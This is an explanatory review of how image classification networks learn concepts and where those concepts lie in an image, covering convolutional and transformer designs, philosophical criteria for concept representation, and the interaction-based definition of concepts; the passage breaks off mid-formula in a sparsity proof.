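# What concepts a deep network learns, and where they lie in an image

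## How an image network works, and the two questions asked of it

An image classification network is a program that takes a photograph and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pickup truck" or "beagle". It is an artificial neural network, which is a chain of simple arithmetic steps called layers. The multipliers in these steps, called weights, are set by a training procedure. The procedure starts from random weights, runs labelled photographs through the network, measures the error in the class scores and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. ImageNet, the best-known training set, has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its labels give only the class of each photograph, not that a pickup truck has wheels or where in the photograph they are.

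Researchers have found that some of the numbers inside a trained network rise and fall with things people have words for, such as wheels or grass. They call these patterns concepts and use them to explain the network's output. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the presence of wheels may help explain why a network classifies an image as a vehicle. It is hard to tell whether a given pattern deserves the name "wheel" and which part of the photograph it belongs to. Both answers depend on how the network turns the photograph into a class score.

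### One photograph in a convolutional network

Suppose the photograph shows a red pickup truck in front of a hedge, with its front wheel near the lower left corner. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, the photograph is a block of 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network processes this block with filters, which are small arrays of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative result with zero. The result is an activation, the general term for any number, or vector of numbers, that a network computes inside a layer for a given input. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large activation wherever a vertical edge separates a bright area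 on the left from a dark one on the right. Training often produces filters like this in the early layers. Some closely match edge detectors that engineers had designed by hand, as Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*.

Later layers apply their filters to the activations of the layer before, so they can combine edges into corners, curves and larger shapes. A widely used design, ResNet, comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. In its 50-layer version the grid shrinks in stages while the number of activations at each position grows:

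| Stage | Grid of positions | Numbers at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First layer | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| After pooling | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | none | 1,000 in total |

Each grid in the middle rows is a feature map, which contains a layer's activations as one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each position. The last feature map therefore has 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. One filter's activations over the whole grid form a channel. A unit is either a channel or, in layers without a grid, a single neuron, which is one entry in the layer's vector. If channel 300 of the last feature map has an activation of 5 at the lower left position and nearly 0 at the other 48, a researcher may suspect that this unit is related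 to the wheel.

From the last feature map to the class score there are only two steps. The first is global average pooling, in which the network takes the mean of each channel over the 49 positions. The second is a weighted sum. Writing $\bar a_k$ for the mean of channel $k$, the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck}\,\bar a_k,$$

where training has fixed the weights $w_{ck}$ and the constant $b_c$. A final function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities. A mean does not depend on the order of the numbers that go into it, so one could shuffle the 49 vectors of the last feature map at random and every class score would stay the same. The score for "pickup truck" thus carries no record of where the wheel was. To recover that, a researcher has to go back at least as far as the feature map.

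Even there the position of an activation is only a rough guide, because each activation depends on an area of the photograph and not on a point. This area is its receptive field: the part of the input image that can influence the activation. For a chain of layers with filter widths $k_l$ and step sizes $s_l$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the receptive field in pixels as

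$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

ResNet's first layer has filters 7 pixels wide, so each activation there depends on a square of 7 by 7 pixels. The next operation keeps the largest activation in each window of 3 by 3 positions. Neighbouring positions are 2 pixels apart in the image, so the receptive field widens by 2 × 2 pixels, to 11. After all the convolutional layers of the 50-layer network, it is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the photograph. The receptive fields of neighbouring positions in the 7 by 7 grid have centres 32 pixels apart, but each field is much larger than a tile of 32 by 32 pixels. By the figures that Araujo and colleagues give, even the receptive field of a corner position covers the entire photograph. The activation at the lower left could therefore in principle depend on the hedge at the upper right, although pixels near the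 centre of a receptive field usually have far more influence than those at its edge.

### The same photograph in a vision transformer

The other main kind of image network uses no sliding filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design made for sequences of words, to sequences of image patches. This vision transformer cuts the photograph of the truck into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, which in the smallest version, ViT-Base, also has 768 entries. It then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training these place vectors contain no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

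The result is a patch token for each square, a vector that the network updates at each layer. The network also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no part of the image. In ViT-Base, all 197 vectors pass through 12 layers, and each layer has two steps. In the first, self-attention, the network adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, computing the weights from the vectors themselves. In the second, a small two-layer network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone, so the patches over the wheel can affect the score for "pickup truck" only by passing information to the class token through self-attention.

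Self-attention connects every patch with every other, so a patch token's receptive field is the whole photograph from the first layer on. A token can still keep its connection with a particular place. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured, over many images, how similar the vector at one position in a network's last block is to each patch of the input. In vision transformers with a class token, the vectors for interior patches were most similar to their own patch. In ResNets, the vector at a position was about equally similar to a broad area of the image. Part of the difference comes from how the network produces its class score at the very end. When Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with average pooling in place of the class token, the connection between token and place became much weaker. The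 position of an activation is therefore better evidence about the image in some networks than in others.

### Units and directions

Single units, or neurons, are often a poor guide to the concepts a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Much current work therefore looks at combinations of units.

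Researchers usually describe a combination geometrically. A vector of 2,048 activations is a point in the layer's activation space, which has 2,048 axes, one for each unit. A direction is a vector in that space. To measure how strongly an activation vector $h$ points along a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers project $h$ onto $v$ by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

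A toy layer with three units shows why this can help. Suppose the activation vector is (2, 0, 1) at the position over the truck's wheel and (2, 3, 0) at a position over the hedge. The first unit has the value 2 at both positions, so it doesn't distinguish them. The direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 over the wheel and 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2 over the hedge. If the same direction separated wheels from other things across thousands of photographs, it would be a candidate for the concept "wheel", and the projection would be the concept's strength at each position. A single unit is the special case where the direction runs along one axis. The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues discuss both support and counterexamples, so a search restricted to directions may miss some of what a network has learned.

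### The "what" question and the "where" question

The "what" question is which patterns in a network's activations are concepts the network has learned. These patterns could be units, directions or something more complicated. The "where" question is which part of an image a concept belongs to. "Belongs to" can refer to the positions in a layer where the concept is active, or to the pixels that caused it to be active. The two may not coincide, because receptive fields can be as wide as the photograph.

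*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two questions in this form. One of its examples shows that answering one question can leave the other open. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces put three people into the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. For all three, a heat map of the pixels relevant to the estimate highlighted the region around the eyes, but the units that mattered in that region differed. From images associated with each unit, the researchers interpreted the relevant features as large irises and round eyes for the child, visible eyebrows and more of the white of the eye for the younger adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest person. The heat maps alone would have suggested that the network was doing much the same thing in all three cases.

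Several common tools look as if they compete to answer the same question, when in fact their outputs concern different things:

- A class attribution map is a heat map of how much each part of the image contributed to the network's output for a class, so it locates evidence for "pickup truck" without identifying what that evidence is.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label chosen by people, so it tests whether the activations contain enough information to tell photographs with wheels from photographs without them.
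- A concept discovery method looks for recurring patterns in the activations without any such labels, and people then have to work out what each pattern stands for, if it stands for anything.

These results can differ without contradicting each other. A probe for "wheel" may succeed on a network whose class scores don't depend on wheels, because a layer can contain information that doesn't affect the output. A class attribution map may highlight the wheel because of the dark shadow beneath it. A discovery method may return a single pattern that covers wheels, plates and clock faces, a pattern nobody had thought to train a probe for.

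### Why the questions are still open

Philosophers have never settled what a concept is, and Freiesleben reviewed the machine-learning literature and found it vague about what it means for a network to represent a learned one. Recent exact definitions still differ. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as any function that gives each input a value between 0 and 1, so it is a property of images whether or not a network has learned it. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which may have no natural description in human terms. Two teams can therefore look at the same activations, disagree about how many concepts there are, and both be right by their own definitions.

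The other obstacle would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. Researchers can check a class prediction against the photograph's label, but they have no independent list of what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on artificial activations for which the right answer was known. These activations were built from 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Three variants accounted for 67 to 73 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting, so the method can work. With a real network, however, researchers would have had only the variance figures, which did not reveal the failure. Artificial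 test beds such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore supply the true directions along with the data.

A plausible interpretation is also not enough to show that a network has learned a concept. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites earlier findings that sparse autoencoders and heat maps of relevant pixels give plausible interpretations even for untrained networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

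For the "where" question, people can partly make up for the missing list by marking where the wheel is in a photograph. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared concepts with images in this way to test a family of methods that explain a trained network's predictions through named concepts. The concepts ranked most important were often not in the image. When they were, the heat maps often covered the whole object or the wrong part of it. Such a mismatch is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the network failed to learn the concept or the method failed to find it.

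## What would make something inside a network a concept

Wheels are a useful test case because researchers have reported wheel detectors in real networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which Olah and colleagues examined a network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. The network had learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies in order to detect cars. Suppose that a late layer of some image network has a pattern, either a unit or a direction, with large values for photographs of wheels. Is this pattern the network's concept of a wheel?

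Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal pattern that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends this distinction to people who study networks. A researcher may correctly identify a pattern that matters inside the network but be wrong that it is about wheels. The vehicle can also be hard to find. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), vehicles are generally not individual neurons or even sets of neurons, because a network's activations often match a simple account of the task only after a transformation such as a rotation.

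### Being active and having an effect

Freiesleben leaves open what concepts are and looks at what they do. Someone who has a concept can tell, more or less well, which things it applies to, and can also do certain tasks with it. A child who has learned addition, for example, can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben turns these abilities into two conditions that a part of a network must meet to represent a learned concept:

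- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the network receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or altering the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

For the wheel pattern, a researcher would first check its activation on photographs of wheels. The researcher would then set the pattern to zero and see whether the network got worse at tasks for which it had used wheels, such as telling pickup trucks from boats. The coactivation condition should also require the pattern to stay close to zero on photographs without wheels, since a unit that is active on every photograph is also active on every wheel. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their example of a neuron for the word "blue", which has to stay close to zero for other words. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is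 causally relevant to it. Their account is otherwise close to Freiesleben's pair of conditions.

A pattern can meet one condition but not the other. Freiesleben's main example of coactivation without a clear role comes from network dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues. They compared the image region where a channel is most active with the region that people had marked as, say, an airplane. The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if it scored at least 0.04, and even the best examples they showed reached only about 0.3. In one ResNet, up to 37 channels qualified as airplane detectors. In follow-up work, removing channels reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case.

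Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little damage, and takes this as evidence that they don't represent airplanes. The low match scores are a good reason for doubt, but this inference is weaker. If the 37 units share one job, removing one may have little effect while removing all of them makes the network fail, and an average over other removals can't show whether this is so. Similarly, a small loss after removing one wheel unit shows that the network can do without that unit, but the network may still depend on wheels.

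*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gives an example of each kind of failure in a network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Removing features selected for their match with a named concept left the robot's success rate at 93 percent. Removing a feature that tracked the robot's motor commands and had little connection with any concept lowered success by 14 percentage points. Image classifiers also seem to have active features that they don't need for a prediction. *VisionLogic* (2025) separates the features active in a photograph from those needed to explain the prediction, and reports that one feature is often enough to reproduce the prediction. A wheel feature could therefore be active on a photograph of a truck without being needed to classify it.

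The reverse case, a role without coactivation, is less familiar. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a positive input from something else. For example, a unit that helps to recognise boats could have a positive weight from a water detector and a negative weight from a wheel detector, so it would be most active for images with water and no wheels.

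To test whether real networks do this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that activated each final-layer channel most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the mean activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least. ResNet-50 showed a similar drop, from 0.18 to 0.03, with 0.16 for random patches. In a vision transformer the change was smaller, from −0.14 to −0.24, with −0.18 for random patches. The researchers also repeatedly found that parts of one class, such as a breed of dog, suppressed a channel important for a closely related class.

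They also showed that an encoded absence can do harm. In a training set of skin photographs, they put a colourful patch on every benign image and on no malignant one. They then trained a network with a penalty for using the patch as evidence for "benign". When malignant test images had the patch, the network classified only 17 percent of them correctly, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Extending the penalty to the "malignant" output raised the figure to 43 percent.

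Removing the imagined boat unit would change how wheels affect the prediction, so the unit meets the functional-role condition for "wheel". But it is least active when a wheel is in view, so Freiesleben's pair of conditions excludes it. That is reasonable for someone looking for a wheel detector, but a full account of what the network does with wheels would have to include the unit.

### What the pattern is about

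Even a pattern that meets both conditions might represent dark rings, or whatever touches the road under a vehicle, rather than wheels. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains why correlation can't settle which of these it represents. On the most permissive notion of representation, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once. Stricter notions also require that the information be useful, that it be in a format later steps could easily read, or that the system actually use it. A successful linear probe for "wheel" is evidence that the information is in a readable format, but not that the network uses it.

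The permissive notion also can't account for mistakes. Suppose the wheel pattern becomes active on a clock face. If the pattern represents whatever it correlates with, it represents both wheels and clock faces, so the response isn't an error. To call it an error, we need a reason to say that the pattern represents only wheels, and the way the network uses the pattern can provide one. If the network adds the activation to its scores for vehicles, a clock face will wrongly raise those scores.

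*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists the possibility of misrepresentation, along with information and use, as a criterion for representation. It describes a network that represents two different inputs as the same and therefore gives a wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, which also appears in an earlier list by Harding. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. The disagreement affects the question of where a concept lies in an image, because a pattern can be active in the wrong place only if it can misrepresent.

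Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives a mixed answer to whether better detection methods could settle a concept's content. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it covers, from its meaning, which includes relations such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. There is evidence that networks learn some of these relations. In work by Bau and colleagues, a network trained to classify scenes had an airplane detector that was useful for recognizing both "airfield" and "hangar". Airplanes were not among the classes it had to predict, so the detector was more than a copy of a class label. A wheel pattern that helped a network recognize trucks, buses and bicycles would be similar evidence.

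All the methods that Räz examines specify or recognise a concept through a limited set of examples, which can never determine its meaning. This raises two old philosophical problems. The first is van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a limited list may still be false. If a method's list contains "wheel" but not "dark ring", the method can label a pattern that detects dark rings as "wheel". Letting people inspect the active regions avoids the list but raises the second problem, Quine's indeterminacy of reference. One region fits many descriptions, so where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

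As a partial remedy, Räz proposes combining methods that have different weaknesses, and testing them on synthetic images with labels for the parts as well as the classes. Agreement between methods would be some evidence that a concept has been named correctly, but methods that all work from limited examples could agree on the same wrong name. Synthetic images look more promising because they can separate the things a pattern might represent. For example, a researcher could use images of a dark ring painted on a wall and a wheel made of pale wood to test whether a pattern represents dark rings or wheels. Images of ordinary trucks would help less, because their wheels usually look like dark rings.

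### Stand-ins for concepts

A network might use a wheel pattern well and still lack the concept of a wheel. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) starts from a modest idea of concepts, on which some animals have them. A grey parrot called Alex could answer questions about whether objects had the same colour or shape, including objects it had never seen. Boge adopts an account by Newen and Bartels, on which this success suggests a minimal semantic net. On this account, an animal with a concept of red must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. Concepts are also plastic, since a person can keep enriching them with links to other concepts.

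Boge argues that networks have something less than concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. An internal structure is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the causal role of a concept in all of those tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set. The evidence comes from a second study by Bau and colleagues, who examined a network that generates images. When they set more and more of the units associated with trees to zero, the images contained fewer and fewer trees, so the units played the causal role of a concept in this task.

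The same study identified units that produced flaws such as vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges. A person would hardly learn that smudges belong in bedrooms the way beds do. Boge concludes that the network had learned statistical correlations between sets of pixels, and that attributing a semantic net to it explains little. He considers the reply that the network simply had one more concept, "greyish-violet smudge", and finds it contrived. However, the smudges are better evidence about the smudge units than about the tree units, and a network with some meaningless units could also have meaningful ones. Boge presents the argument as a reason for caution, and thinks concepts may become easier to attribute to systems that take several kinds of input.

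On this view, the wheel pattern is a proxy if it raises the scores for vehicles as recognising a wheel would. To be a concept, it would also need the right links to other concepts, such as axles and rolling, and Boge doubts that training towards a single objective can produce them. Some evidence suggests that the links in image networks differ from people's. In their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues show a hierarchy of classes obtained by clustering concept vectors from the last layer of a small ResNet. It groups classes by how similar their typical backgrounds look, whereas WordNet, a database of English words, groups them by zoology.

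*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises a different doubt, about the sense of "represent" that Freiesleben borrows from science. In this sense, the letter *m* in Newton's law represents mass because physicists interpret it that way. The paper argues that ordinary deep networks lack this interpretation.

### Whether people must be able to name it

Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. In much research on image networks, only human concepts count as concepts. According to Lee and colleagues, the most common definition of a concept is a notion that can be described in natural language, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear".

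In practice, researchers use the word "concept" more loosely. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: A Survey*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) found it applied to four kinds of things: attributes that people define in advance, such as "beak"; short written descriptions of a class; clusters of similar samples that a network has learned; and prototypes, which are training images or parts of them. The clusters and prototypes may have no name when a researcher finds them. Barez and colleagues don't require a name at all. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts.

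The strictest link to language is in the formal definition by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. A concept is a set of sentences $T$ together with a set of objects $M$, such that

$$M = \beta(T), \qquad T = \gamma(M),$$

where $\beta(T)$ is the set of all objects that satisfy every sentence in $T$, and $\gamma(M)$ is the set of all sentences true of every object in $M$. Take four objects (a truck wheel, a bicycle wheel, a clock face and a plate) and two sentences, "it is a wheel" and "it is round". The two wheels and the two sentences form a concept, because both sentences are true of both wheels and of nothing else. All four objects form another concept with "it is round" alone.

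Suppose the network's pattern is active only for the truck wheel and the clock face. The one sentence true of both is "it is round", but that is also true of the bicycle wheel and the plate, so the pattern corresponds to no concept in this vocabulary. If people add the sentence "it has a thick dark rim", and it is true of only the truck wheel and the clock face, the pattern corresponds to a concept, although the network hasn't changed. By this definition, whether a network has learned a concept depends partly on the vocabulary of the person examining it.

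That matters because there is evidence that networks also rely on things people have no words for. Adding noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues, who trace such errors to patterns that reliably predict the class in ordinary photographs but that people don't use. A typical sweater texture, for instance, can strongly predict sweaters even though people go by other cues. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that there are many more useful concepts of the non-human kind.

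A definition that requires a name therefore leaves out some of what a network has learned. But without that requirement, researchers lose their easiest check, which is to compare the pattern with examples that people have labelled. "Distinct" and "reusable" are a weak replacement, since the broader definition sets no threshold for either. Requiring a name makes sense in explanations for people, but the broader definition is better for an inventory of what a network has learned, provided the researcher also shows that the pattern has an effect.

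### What each account implies about location

"Where is the wheel?" means something different under each account, so the answer depends partly on which definition of a concept is chosen. The table applies the accounts to the photograph of the red pickup truck. Its answers are invented but possible. It also includes another account, which defines a concept as a joint effect of several image parts.

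| What makes it the concept "wheel" | What its location is | Possible answer for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| People apply the word "wheel" to it | The region that people would mark | The front wheel |
| An internal pattern is active for wheels | The positions in the layer where the pattern is active | Two neighbouring positions at the lower left of the 7 × 7 grid |
| Several image parts have a joint effect on the output | The parts that must appear together | The tyre and the wheel arch |
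| The pattern plays a role in the prediction | The parts of the image that matter to that role | The tyre and the shadow under the truck |

All four answers could be true of one network. The pattern could be active at the lower left because of a shadow that extends well to the right, since the receptive fields there cover the whole photograph. Lee and colleagues point out that most methods for finding concepts in parts of an image still assume that a concept appears in a layer's activations at the place matching its location in the image.

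The definition also determines what counts as an error. A heat map for "wheel" that highlights the shadow is wrong if the concept is what people call a wheel, but right if the map is meant to show what the pattern's role in the network depends on. Aysel and colleagues often found that heat maps for a named concept covered the wrong part of an object. Those maps are wrong according to people's labels, but they may still accurately show what the network responded to.

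An absent concept has no location in the photograph. If a missing wheel helps a network recognise a boat, an ordinary class attribution map of the boat can highlight the water and the hull, but not the absent wheel. Hesse and colleagues get around this by computing the map for one class on images of other classes. Computing the "boat" map on the photograph of the pickup truck, for example, should show the wheel as evidence against a boat.

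## Defining a concept as an interaction between parts of an image

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University defines a concept as a set of image parts that affects a network's output only when all of them are visible. To find these sets, the researchers divide an image into parts, hide the parts in every combination and record one output of the network each time, without looking at units or directions. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the definition with an example from language. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together contribute the meaning "calm down", and hiding any one of them removes that contribution. In a photograph of a pickup truck, a tyre and a wheel arch could work together in the same way.

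### A worked example with a face

To hide a part, researchers replace it with a masking value, such as the average colour over the dataset. Let $v(T)$ be the network's output when only the parts in the set $T$ are left unmasked. The group usually takes this output to be the log odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The effect of a set of parts $S$ is then

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

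where $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$, called the order of the interaction. The formula comes from game theory. John Harsanyi published it in 1963 as a measure of what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of the smaller groups within it, so the effects are called Harsanyi interactions. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, give an equivalent recipe: take the change in output when the parts in $S$ are unmasked, and subtract the effects of all smaller sets within $S$.

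Suppose a face detector gives the following invented outputs for a photograph with three parts:

| Parts left unmasked | Output $v$ | Interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth | 0 | 0 |
| Nose and mouth | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes and nose | 1 | 0 |
| Eyes and mouth | 1 | 0 |
| Eyes, nose and mouth | 5 | 4 |

The eyes contribute 1 on their own. Adding only the nose or only the mouth to the eyes doesn't change the output, so those pairs have no effect. For all three parts, the formula gives 5 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 4. The interactions add up to 1 + 4 = 5, the output for the whole face. They also give the right output for every masked version. For example, with the mouth hidden, only the effect of the eyes remains, and the output is 1.

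A class attribution map would lose some of this information. The Shapley value, a common attribution score, divides each interaction equally among its parts. The eyes get 1 + 4/3, or about 2.33, and the nose and mouth get about 1.33 each. A network that added 2.33 for eyes, 1.33 for a nose and 1.33 for a mouth, with no interaction between them, would get the same scores.

This definition specifies where a concept lies more fully than what the concept is. $S$ is a list of image parts, so it gives the location directly. The interaction of 4 belongs to the eyes, nose and mouth, and finding this doesn't require tracing an activation back through a receptive field as wide as the photograph. But the location is only as fine as the parts, and the formula doesn't show whether the network responds to their colour, texture or shape.

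### AND and OR interactions

The formula above describes an AND relationship, in which every part has to be visible, but sometimes any one of several parts is enough. Suppose either of a truck's two visible wheels raises the score by 1, and the second wheel adds nothing. The formula gives 1 for the front wheel, 1 for the rear wheel and −1 for the pair, so it describes one simple rule with three interactions. The number of interactions grows quickly with the number of parts. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, mention a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. With ten such patches, the formula would produce 1,023 interactions of equal size.

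Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one part of the set is visible. If $N$ is the set of all parts, the OR effect of a non-empty set is

$$I_{\text{OR}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L),$$

where $N \setminus L$ means all parts except those in $L$. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that this is the AND formula with masked and unmasked swapped. For the truck, it gives 1 for the pair of wheels and 0 for each wheel alone.

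With AND interactions only, exactly one set of effects adds up to the right output on every masked image. With both AND and OR interactions, there are twice as many effects as outputs, so many combinations fit equally well. The researchers choose the combination with the smallest sum of absolute effects, and usually accept a small error to shorten the list further. According to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), a later extraction method of this kind produced fewer interactions than the original formula, and more of them were shared between networks. The number of concepts the researchers report for a network therefore depends partly on a preference for short explanations.

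### Four tests

The interactions would add up to the output whether or not they were concepts, so the sum isn't evidence that they are. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) identifies the formula as the Möbius transform, which can rewrite any function of this kind. If someone replaced the eight outputs in the face example with random numbers, the new interactions would add up to those numbers just as exactly. An untrained network's interactions also add up exactly to its output.

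In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raised the possibility that the interactions were only a mathematical transformation, and proposed four tests that real concepts should pass. Their image tasks were to tell handwritten threes from other digits (the MNIST dataset), faces with glasses from faces without (CelebA), and birds from patches of background (CUB). They also used tables of numbers and 3D scans of objects. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they marked about 8 to 10 parts in each sample by hand. A face had nine, including the forehead, each eye and the chin.

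The first test was whether a few interactions account for most of the output. Li and Zhang called an interaction salient if its absolute effect was more than 5 percent of the largest in the same sample, and found roughly 20 to 80 salient interactions per sample. A face with nine parts has 512 possible sets, so this would be about 4 to 16 percent of them. That share is small, but 80 interactions are a lot for a person to read.

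The second test was whether the same interactions recur in different samples of a class. With a stricter threshold of 10 percent, a list of 30 to 100 frequent interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent of those salient in a sample. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), a newer paper from the group, reports that 100 interactions covered 83 percent for a ResNet-50 that recognises glasses. A random list of that length would cover about 10 percent, so chance does not explain the recurrence. However, marking the parts by hand makes recurrence more likely, because "left eye" refers to the same thing in every face.

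To test whether interactions transfer across networks, Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks on the same task. Between 50 and 95 percent of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the share was higher for the strongest interactions. For randomly chosen sets, the overlap was usually below 5 percent.

A harder version of this test gave weaker results. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. Interactions shared by both networks accounted for only 42.7 percent of the positive interaction effect in one network and 31.6 percent of the negative effect. Interactions that most need several parts to appear together were among the least likely to recur. The overlap was only about 33 percent for sets of six parts, compared with more than 70 percent for single parts.

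The last test was whether an interaction consistently pushes the output in the same direction, either towards a class or away from it. For each interaction, Li and Zhang calculated the share of cases in which its effect had the more common sign. The average share, weighted by how often each interaction occurred, was usually above 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5.

Li and Zhang also looked for networks that would fail. When they gave some training samples random labels or added noise to the samples, the interactions transferred less well and pushed the networks' outputs less consistently. Both experiments used tables of wifi signal strengths, so they show little about images. In a third experiment, they coloured the birds blue and the backgrounds red. The networks classified every image correctly, and interactions between several parts contributed little.

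They describe this third case as a failure to learn concepts. But such a network may well have learned the concept "blue" in the ordinary sense, and the formula would record this as separate effects of single parts. Passing the first test also proves little on its own. A network that only adds up the effects of separate parts passes easily because it has at most one interaction per part.

### What the sparsity proof establishes

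Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that salient interactions must be few if a network meets three conditions:

- No set of more than $M$ parts has an effect, for some $M$ smaller than the total number of parts $n$.
- The average output rises, or at least doesn't fall, as more parts become visible. The average is over all ways of choosing which parts to unmask.
- The average output doesn't collapse when parts are hidden. With $m'$ parts visible it is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times the average with $m$ parts visible, for some constant $p$. If $p = 1$, hiding half the parts at most halves the average.

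The proof works through these averages, because together they determine the total effect of all interactions of each order. Suppose the effects of all three-part interactions add up to 10, and an effect has to reach 0.5 to be salient. If all the effects are positive, at most 20 can be salient. If positive and negative effects partly cancel, so that the total is only a quarter of the sum of absolute effects, the limit rises to 80. In general, the number of salient interactions of order $k$ is at most of the order of

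$$\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|},$$

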